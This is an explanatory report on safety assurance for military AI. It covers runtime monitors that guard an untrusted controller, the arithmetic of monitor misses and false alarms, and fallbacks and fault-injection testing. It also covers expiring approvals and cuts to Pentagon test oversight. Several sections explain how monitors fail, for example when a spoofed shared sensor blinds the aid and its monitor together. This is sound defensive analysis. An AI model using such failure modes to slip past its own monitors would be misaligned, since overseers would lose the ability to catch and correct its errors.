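The untrusted controller here is the pilot, and the monitor works the same way whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or concentrated too long on a target. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* explains that the recovery starts at the last instant, so pilots can fly low the rest of the time.

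*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports that the system had four confirmed saves by September 2016. Popular Science reported two more from 2020, when F-16 pilots lost consciousness over Nevada. In one case, the software took over at about 2,600 feet. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a meeting between the squadron that tested the system on the F-16 and a trainee whose life it saved.

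Totals for the aircraft and pilots saved by Auto GCAS vary, probably because the organisations counted at different times. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one flown by a disoriented pilot in Alaska. Auto GCAS has been on the F-35 since 2019, and Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows crews still working on it for F-16s in May 2026.

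These saves are strong evidence that the system works, even without a comparison group, because an unconscious pilot in a diving jet would almost certainly have died. How often it works is less certain from this evidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that flying a sound aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. But even if it had worked in 12 out of 12 emergencies, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 22%. A list of saves also leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent and any times it pulled up unnecessarily.

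The system's task is unusually easy for a safety monitor because the ground doesn't move, engineers mapped it in advance, and climbing away from it is nearly always safe. The navy has no such map of airliners, and a monitor that could always recognise an airliner would make the ship's aid unnecessary. At best, a monitor could check for simpler signs that an aircraft may be civilian. For example, it could block a "hostile" label when the aircraft follows a published air route at a steady height and answers as a civilian. This would prevent some mistakes, but an enemy pilot could imitate all of these signs.

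### What a monitor does to the error rate

Suppose 1% of the aid's labels are hazardous, and a monitor misses 5% of those. If the monitor's misses are independent of whatever caused the aid's mistakes, the share of labels that are hazardous and get through is

1% × 5% = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000

This is a twentyfold improvement, which retraining the aid might never achieve. But the two are unlikely to be fully independent, because jamming or fog that confuses the aid may also confuse the monitor. Even a modest shared weakness removes much of the benefit:

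| Monitor | Hazardous labels that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 |
| Misses 5%, independently | 1 in 2,000 |
| Misses a tenth through a shared cause, and 5% of the rest | about 1 in 690 |
| Misses half because of a shared cause | 1 in 200 |

A second monitor that also missed 5% of failures, independently of the first, would in theory reduce the rate of undetected failures to 1 in 40,000. But it would add almost nothing if the same jammer blinded both monitors.

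The monitor also makes false alarms. Suppose it blocks 2% of sound labels. In 10,000 tracks, about ten weeks' traffic for the ship, it catches 95 of the 100 hazardous labels and blocks 198 of the 9,900 sound ones, so about two thirds of its 293 interventions are unnecessary. The crew would see about 20 needless interventions a week and fewer than 10 useful ones, and they might start to override the monitor out of habit. To make at least half of the interventions useful, engineers would need to cut the false-alarm rate to below about 1%.

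The navy could also lose the improvement by becoming less careful about the aid. If having a monitor led it to accept an aid that made hazardous mistakes 4% of the time, 1 in 500 labels would be a hazardous mistake that the monitor missed, even if the monitor's misses were independent.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires several elements of fail-safe design. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Designers must minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures. Operators need clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive's AI principles also require that forces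 be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

The directive defines failure broadly, listing causes that include human error, degraded communications, jamming, spoofing (false signals), decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The requirement therefore still covers a contractor's weapon if an enemy decoy causes it to attack the wrong target. But the directive calls for unintended engagements to be reduced to "acceptable levels" without setting a numerical limit, so someone still has to decide what level is acceptable.

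Limits on time and ammunition are especially useful in war because they work without recognizing targets. If a simple counter let the eight-missile drone from the earlier example fire only once before it needed new approval, each failure would cause one wrong attack instead of eight. An area limit is less dependable because it needs accurate position data, which an enemy may be able to falsify.

These provisions may have changed since June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive. The directive was still current that month, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

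The memorandum also limits who may shut a system down. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that no company or other entity should be able to disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval. This protects troops from losing the system during a battle, but a contractor that finds a dangerous fault might have to wait for permission to switch the system off.

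### When holding fire is not safe

On a quiet patrol, a monitor that holds fire whenever it can't confirm a label costs the ship little. Under missile attack, each false alarm may let a missile through. If the monitor wrongly blocks 2% of necessary shots and 20 missiles arrive, the chance that it blocks at least one of those shots is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If 1% of 1,000 firing decisions are hazardous, the monitor still stops about 9.5 hazardous shots, but it also blocks about 20 necessary ones. Holding fire is then the better response only if a hazardous shot does more than about twice as much harm as blocking a necessary one. During a heavy missile attack with no civilian aircraft nearby, a hazardous shot probably isn't that much more harmful.

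The directive says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements while still meeting mission objectives, not taking the least possible risk by never engaging targets.

The ship therefore needs a fallback that can still defend it. If the learned aid fails, a rule-based mode could engage only tracks that approach fast and just above the waves, which no airliner does. This is graceful degradation, because the ship keeps its protection against one common kind of missile but not against aircraft or missiles that dive from high altitude. The crew could select this mode during an attack and return to holding fire afterwards. But they could also forget to switch back, and confusion about an automatic mode may have contributed to one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

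### When the link to the operator fails

A drone that loses contact with its operator can continue, circle, return home or land. Any of these can be dangerous. A drone that returns may lead the enemy to its launch site, and one that lands may give the enemy its software.

An enemy can also cut contact deliberately. If every drone turns back when its link fails, an enemy who can jam 40% of the links can stop 40% of the missions without hitting a drone. If the drones continue instead, jamming won't stop them, but operators can't stop a drone while its link is jammed.

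The directive doesn't expressly require a weapon to stop just because it has lost its link, and appears to let it continue if it can still complete the engagement within its limits. Otherwise the weapon must stop, because it has no way to get further input.

A reasonable compromise is to let a drone that loses its link finish an attack on a target the operator approved within, say, the past two minutes, but not choose a new one. The drone can enforce the time limit with its own clock. The limit wouldn't protect a school bus that stopped beside the target after the link failed, so it should be shorter where civilians are likely to be near.

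### A monitor that relies on the same sensor

The switching rule is no more reliable than the measurements it uses. If an enemy makes the ship's radar show an airliner as a fast, diving aircraft, the aid may label it hostile, and a monitor that checks speed and height on the same radar will miss the error, even though both components are working as designed. Such deception can raise the share of hazardous labels the monitor misses from its usual 5% to half.

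Auto GCAS also depends on GPS and a terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. If false GPS signals shifted the jet's apparent position by several miles, and no other equipment on board detected the error, the software would compare the jet's path with the wrong terrain. It might then pull the jet up over a plain, or fail to pull it up before a ridge.

A safeguard that acts on a false measurement can cause a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby list the Boeing 737 MAX among recent system failures. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, an automatic function repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave false readings.

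Bloomfield and Rushby recommend diversity and several layers of protection, with conventionally engineered guards at the bottom. On the ship, one layer could be an infrared camera, which radar jamming doesn't affect. If the radar-based monitor misses half of the hazardous labels and the camera catches 80% of the missed ones, 1 in 1,000 get through instead of 1 in 200. The camera would add its own false alarms and would be little use in fog. When the camera and radar disagree, the system may not be able to tell which is right, so it still needs a fallback that is safe either way.

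### An operator with seconds to take over

Designers often make a person the fallback, but the person may not have enough time. Suppose radar first detects a missile 18 kilometres away, travelling at 600 metres per second, so it will arrive in 30 seconds. If the ship must launch its own missile at least 12 seconds before impact and the aid takes 3 seconds to produce a label, the operator has 15 seconds. An operator who needs 10 seconds to notice a warning, understand it and decide can handle one track, but not two at once, which would take 20 seconds.

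Richard and colleagues note that AI agents shorten this window further. Agents can delegate work to one another, which gives operators more to supervise. They conclude that having an operator present is not enough to establish oversight. They consider executable constraints, which software enforces while the agent runs, a more promising basis for a narrow assurance claim, provided that the methods for checking these constraints mature. For instance, separate software could prevent an agent that proposes targets from sending orders to a weapon.

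American doctrine may be moving towards relying more on people as monitors. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting guidance approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In either arrangement, the person's miss rate matters as much as a machine's.

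The navy should therefore count an operator as a fallback only after ordinary crews have successfully taken over in trials, without warning and in the time available. If they can't, the system needs an automatic fallback for the first few seconds, after which the operator can decide what to do.

### Testing the fallback

A fallback may run so rarely that nobody learns from normal use whether it works. Testers can find out by injecting faults, which means causing failures deliberately. The Department of Defense autonomy guidebook recommends giving testers an interface through which they can alter sensor readings, introduce software faults and override control algorithms. It also recommends "failure path testing", which follows a failure from its start to see whether the system detects it, reports it and recovers. The ship's testers might try these:

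| Injected fault | What the testers check |
|---|---|
| The radar picture freezes | How soon the monitor detects that the data have stopped changing |
| The network link fails | Whether the fallback can work without it |
| The monitor crashes | Whether the aid stops showing labels or carries on unguarded |
| False data reach the aid and the monitor together | Whether any other component detects the problem |
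| The fallback starts during an attack | Whether the ship can still defend itself |

By the exact formula behind the rule of three, the monitor must catch 59 injected hazards without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5% of hazards of that kind. Another 299 trials of the aid without a hazardous label would show, also with 95% confidence, that no more than 1% of its labels are hazardous. Together, these 358 trials would support the figure of 1 in 2,000 with at least 90% confidence, since either bound could be wrong. Testing the whole system directly would take about 5,990 trials without a failure.

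The saving depends on injected hazards being as easy to detect as real ones. If the testers used only hazardous labels that the aid produced by itself, at a rate of 1 in 100, they would need about 5,900 trials to collect 59, and almost all the saving would disappear. The labels the aid produces by itself are also the most likely to reveal a shared weakness. The guidebook acknowledges that injected faults may not capture the complexity of real conditions, so the navy should include as many of the aid's recorded mistakes as it can find, along with the artificial ones.

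Testers also have to check that the fallback succeeds once the monitor has triggered it. If it fails 2% of the time, the share of labels that are hazardous and cause a failure rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,450:

1% × (5% + 95% × 2%) ≈ 0.069%

Because a software update can break a fallback without affecting normal operation, the guidebook recommends automating these tests and adding them to the regression tests run after each change. On the ship, new radar software might change the message format so that the learned aid can still read the messages but the old rule-based mode can't. Without a fault-injection test, the crew might discover this only when the learned aid failed during an attack.

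## Deciding whether to field a system and when approval lapses

By this stage, the navy has trial results for the ship's aid, live checks on its simulator, a monitor that can block dangerous labels, and a plan for testing in service. An official still has to decide whether that is enough to put the aid on a ship. An assurance case brings the evidence together and records the remaining doubts.

### An assurance case for the ship's aid

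In the paired trial described earlier, the new aid reduced misses from 13.5% to 7% of hostile tracks but raised false hostile calls from 0.375% to 0.75% of the others. Suppose the fleet commander decides that a miss does as much harm as five false hostile calls. If h is the share of tracks that are hostile, the new aid does less harm than the old one when

5 × 6.5% × h > 0.375% × (1 − h)

which is true once h exceeds about 1.1%. On a peacetime patrol, where 0.1% of tracks are hostile, the navy should keep the old aid.

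The trial's estimates are uncertain, so the limit needs a margin. If the true fall in misses is at the low end of its 95% interval (3.2 percentage points) and the true rise in false calls is at the high end (0.83 points), the new aid is better only when h exceeds about 5%. A cautious navy could therefore approve it only where it expects at least 5% of tracks to be hostile. Crews can't calculate that share during a battle, so fleet headquarters would have to decide when the strait counts as a high-threat area.

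The claim might then be that operators using version 1 with the present radar software will do less harm by mislabelling tracks than operators using the old aid. It would apply only for the next six months, in one named strait, while headquarters rates the threat as high. The navy would also set a limit that applies however bad the old aid is, such as calling no more than 1.5% of non-hostile tracks hostile. The trial's 12 false calls in 1,600 tracks give a 95% upper bound of about 1.2% on the false-call rate, so version 1 meets that limit.

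| What the navy has to show | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The new aid does less harm than the old one | Paired trial of 2,000 tracks | How each copes with an enemy who adapts |
| The trial results carry over to the strait | Simulator predictions checked in live trials | Only 60 live tracks with one jammer |
| One wrong label does limited harm | The monitor caught 59 injected hazards out of 59, and ordinary crews took over in time | Faults that affect the aid and the monitor together |
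| The evidence is still current | Regression tests, input monitoring, a running score of mistakes | One ship could take a year to notice that errors have doubled |

The simulator failed its live check with two jammers, so the approval should exclude that condition and require the crew to switch to the old aid when they encounter it.

If the navy judges each of the four parts 95% likely to hold, the chance that all four hold could be as low as 80%. One cause can also undermine several parts at once. A new jammer might confuse the aid, blind the monitor and make it harder to establish which labels were wrong. The error rate would then rise while the running score stayed low. Reviewers who check each row separately would miss this, so someone should check how a single event would affect the whole case.

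If the lifetime chance of firing on an airliner is 1 in 500, as in the earlier example, the service's top acquisition official has to accept the remaining doubt. That official should sign the list of doubts along with the claim, and if the doubts are too serious, can ask for more trials, narrow the limits of use or keep the old aid.

### Approval that expires

The navy could make its approval end in any of these cases:

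- on a date, such as six months after the official signs
- on a change, such as a new version of the aid, new radar software or a move to another theatre
- on a threshold, such as the running score of mistakes reaching its alarm level

If approval lapses only when something changes, someone has to declare the change. If it lapses when performance crosses a threshold, no declaration is needed, but there must be enough tracks of known identity to reveal a problem. A fixed expiry date requires neither, but it may come long after the aid has gone wrong or while it is still working well.

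Under permanent approval, the aid stays in use until someone shows that it has become worse. If approval has an end date, the navy must withdraw the aid unless someone shows that it is still good. The two rules lead to much the same decisions when there is plenty of evidence. But a ship's crew that learns the true identity of five tracks a week has only 130 after six months. If the aid got 3 of them wrong, its error rate could still be as high as 6%, and the navy couldn't show that it beats the old system's 3%. If approval lasted six months, a sound aid would therefore lose it each time it came up for renewal. If ten ships pooled their results and found 26 mistakes in 1,300 tracks, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 2.8%, and the navy could renew.

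The navy should set the date approval lapses by working out how long it will take to collect enough evidence for renewal. If the date is too early, officials will have to withdraw good systems or, more likely, renew their approval without examining the evidence.

Expiry can also do harm. Approval could end in the middle of a battle, so a commander needs the power to extend it briefly, perhaps once and for 14 days, with the reason on record. Unlimited extensions would amount to permanent approval. A contractor might also hold back a useful update because it would end the current approval. The navy can reduce that temptation by repeating only the tests whose results the update could change, although it is hard to be sure which those are with a learned model. To be able to withdraw the aid, the navy also needs to keep the old one installed and crews in practice with it.

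Permanent approval remains reasonable where little changes, as with the depot model that checks engine blades, but it is least suitable for AI that changes often. War on the Rocks reports that an authority to operate, the Pentagon's certificate that a system is secure enough for a government network, can take 12 to 18 months to obtain. A supplier that replaces its model every three months would release four to six new versions in that time. In response, Congress has written into law continuous authorisation, which relies on continued monitoring instead of one long review. Approval of the ship's aid could likewise depend on monitoring its error rates, if the navy had enough outcomes to monitor.

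### Fielding first and testing later

The two main arguments for early fielding are that it provides data from real operations that no testbed can supply, and that it replaces a worse system sooner. Armed forces also have long delays to cut. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major American weapon programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, up from 10 years in 2019. Hegseth told the National War College in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", as quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

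Whether he is right about a particular system depends largely on how quickly its users would find out that it was a mistake. Suppose the existing system gets 3% of labels wrong. The navy thinks there is a 70% chance that a new aid will get 2% wrong at sea and a 30% chance that it will get 6% wrong, and a ten-week trial would settle which. Twenty ships each follow 1,000 tracks a week. If the aid is good, each week of waiting costs the fleet 200 extra wrong labels. If it is bad, each week of using it costs 600. With D as the number of weeks before the navy notices a bad aid and removes it, fielding at once saves on average

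70% × 200 × 10 − 30% × 600 × D = 1,400 − 180D

wrong labels compared with waiting for the trial. That is a gain if D is less than about 8 weeks and a loss if it is more.

Telling an error rate of 6% from one of 2% takes about 130 tracks of known identity. If all 20 ships report five each a week, the navy has enough in less than two weeks, and fielding first is clearly better on this measure. If only one ship reports, it takes 26 weeks, and fielding first is much worse. The argument for fielding quickly is therefore strongest when testing in service is most thorough. The calculation also gives every wrong label the same weight, so it leaves out the possibility that a ship shoots down an airliner in the first week.

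A bad aid can cause about 780 extra mistakes before the navy detects the problem, whether it starts on one ship or 20, because one ship both makes extra mistakes and collects evidence at a twentieth of the rate. Starting with one ship does reduce the harm if the navy makes a special effort to identify that ship's tracks, or if outcomes take weeks to arrive, since 20 ships would keep making mistakes during the wait.

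Schmidt and Guertin (2025), both former directors of the Pentagon's operational test office, recommend something close to this in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They would give front-line units small updates alongside proven systems, in a controlled and reversible way, so that the units help with testing. They also argue that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they haven't been told. They give no data for this, and they have an attachment to the office they ran. But test pilots on the X-62A reportedly switched off agents whose behaviour they didn't trust, which is some evidence that users react this way.

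### Testing that starts too late

Testing at the wrong time can also cause delay. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compares the Pentagon's test policies with the practices leading companies use to develop products quickly. These companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated short cycles, use digital twins (virtual copies of a product that testers can experiment on) and collect users' opinions throughout.

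The Pentagon's policies included some of these practices for software and urgent purchases. They mostly lacked them for major programmes and the "middle tier" (a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding), which together account for most weapons spending. GAO also found that in nearly half of the eight programmes it examined, officials had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy, the plan for buying and developing the system. Air Force testers said that negotiating with a contractor for models and data had sometimes taken an extra year.

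The ship's navy could easily make the same mistake. If the contract for the aid doesn't entitle testers to its output for every track, they can't compare versions track by track, and by the time they ask for that output, the contractor will be able to charge for it.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which would have required the Navy to write agreements with users about regular feedback. The Navy wants to wait for new department-wide acquisition policy before changing its own rules on digital models, and the department's test officials say they can't require testers to be involved early until the acquisition office acts. By August 2026 the Pentagon had carried out none of the 13, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the congressional armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

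The audit examined policies and plans, so it doesn't show how much time the changes would save. GAO drafted it before Hegseth's November 2025 order to reduce test oversight and streamline requirements. GAO did not assess the order but noted that it echoes several of GAO's recommended practices. Both GAO and Hegseth want faster development, but GAO would get it by involving testers earlier.

### The 30-day target and the waiver board

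Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) directs the department's AI office to arrange for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. This is to be a "primary procurement criterion" for models. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to fielding and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

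The board therefore can't waive the operational tests that American law requires for major programmes. But it can probably waive the monitoring plan that Manual 5000.101 requires for a fielded AI system and the retesting that Directive 3000.09 requires after a weapon changes, unless a statute separately requires them. Both requirements are department policy. Waiving a test leaves the doubt that the test would have addressed, and the strategy names nobody to accept that doubt.

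The strategy does provide for learning from use, through continuous field experiments with feedback "within days not years" and updates faster than an enemy can adapt. It also says measures of usage and mission impact should guide future funding. Usage is a poor guide to safety, because a crew that accepts every label without checking will produce high usage figures. Mission impact could be a good guide if it counts mistakes, but the strategy leaves the details to the AI office.

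The 30-day target is for general commercial models, so it doesn't directly cover the ship's specialised aid. But with a fixed supply of outcomes, the more often the navy replaces any system, the less it learns about each version. In 30 days, one ship's crew learns the identity of about 21 tracks, and even if the aid made no mistakes on them, its error rate could be as high as 13%. If the contractor replaced the aid every three months, each version would get about 65 known tracks per ship. With no mistakes, that would lower the upper bound to 4.5%, which is still above the old system's 3%. Pooling results from many ships would help, as would evidence from earlier versions if the new one behaves similarly.

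Stored tests don't have this limit, because testers can run thousands of cases in a day. A 30-day deadline therefore leaves time for a good regression test and a period of silent running, if the tests exist before the model arrives. War on the Rocks argues that such tests mostly don't exist, and that the Pentagon relies on its suppliers' own benchmarks. It also reports that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations under the strategy and has said nothing since about those projects' progress. So there is little public evidence on whether the faster approach works.

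The strategy also requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". A supplier that believed a model was unsafe for some lawful military task would then be unable to forbid that use by contract, so the military would have to set the limits of use in its own assurance case.

### The cut to the operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed in use. The services run their own operational tests. The office approves the test plans for major programmes and reports independently to the defence secretary and Congress.

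Hegseth's Department of Defense memo of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within seven days. He wrote that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. A year later, according to the letter that Warren's office published, the Pentagon had still given Congress no analysis to justify the decision.

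The size of the cut depends on the starting point. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people working there beforehand, so 45 is a cut of about half. Measured against the 126 authorised civilian posts that GAO counted, the civilian side shrank by 76%. The memo allowed a total of 45 positions, although Military Times describes reaching that number by September 2025 as a partial recovery.

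GAO (2026) concluded in June that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some of the fall came from programmes that had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. Only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the office's oversight list by February 2026, and staff worried that the services might use the middle-tier route to avoid tests the law requires.

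Staff also told GAO that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which is needed to judge whether a jamming trial of a system like the ship's aid was realistic. When the contractor support ended, the office lost access to the contractor-managed central store of test data for about two months.

GAO found a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of this happening. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because the office that would document such faults has shrunk, and by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. POGO, a group that monitors government, has archived copies. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

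Congress has pushed back a little. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, although the letter's signatories say the Pentagon is not complying. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) suggests that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of middle-tier programmes. In June, after the cut, the office was still analysing how many people its workload requires.

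A new Autonomous Warfare Command will soon be fielding autonomous weapons as well. Hegseth announced plans for it in September 2026 to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that approves the command's mission of rapidly building and sustaining affordable uncrewed systems. The memo's target is a first working version of the command by 1 October 2027. The deadlines Vincent lists cover robotics careers, talks with Congress about powers to buy equipment, and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

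The command could still take on testing duties as its plans develop. It would be well placed to pool outcomes from every service's drones. But since its success will depend on how many drones it delivers, someone outside it should decide whether those drones are good enough.

### Certification before a contract

ARI, an American policy group, proposes that Congress require suppliers to prove, before they can win a contract, that their AI systems meet standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. A standard model card would record the tests performed, typical training data, known failures and suitable uses. ARI argues that brittleness and opacity come from the design, so it is too late to correct them once operators have the system.

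Certifying the aid before the contract is signed lets the navy insist on data rights and test access while several suppliers are competing, which is much harder once it depends on one of them. But the certificate would cover a version that the supplier will probably change before delivery, and no supplier can show in advance how the ship's crew will use the aid under jamming. Expensive certification might also favour large companies.

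A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. Before signing, the navy could require a score on its independent test set, a list of known failures, and rights to the data needed for later tests. The aid would still have to pass operational tests, and its approval would expire.

ARI also wants the law to give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. Five seconds is better than none, but the operator in the earlier missile example needed ten. A single legal minimum could lead people to treat five seconds as enough without testing whether it is.

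### Keeping generative AI out of weapons

A stricter proposal is to keep generative AI out of weapons altogether. Its supporters can point out that the Pentagon left such models out of Manual 5000.101 because test procedures for them were immature. Nobody can build an assurance case for using a system in a lethal task without knowing how to test it for that task. War on the Rocks cites the HalluLens benchmark, in which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions and invented details about non-existent things up to 94% of the time. The answers are also fluent, which makes them harder for a hurried operator to doubt.

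One reply is that those questions are a poor guide to military tasks. A model that summarises reports it is given may make far fewer mistakes than one answering from memory, but only testing it on that task can show whether it does. Another reply is that staff officers also misread reports, so a ban could keep a worse system in use. The range from 27% to 85% is also a reason to test each model separately.

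It is also hard to define which uses of AI count as controlling a weapon. A ban on generative models that steer missiles would be easy to write, but in the Iran campaign Claude reportedly helped generate and rank targets for people to approve. That isn't control of a weapon in the ordinary sense, yet a mistake there can kill just as many people. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sought the right to forbid its use in fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk.

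The case for excluding a model that would choose and attack targets without a person's approval is strong at present, because a mistake could be lethal and there is no mature way to measure how often mistakes would happen. A complete ban is harder to justify for planning and summarising when testers can compare the model with the staff who do the work now. The Pentagon could cover both uses by refusing approval wherever the supplier and the testers can't produce an assurance case. Unlike a permanent ban, that rule would let the Pentagon approve a model once someone had developed a convincing test for it.
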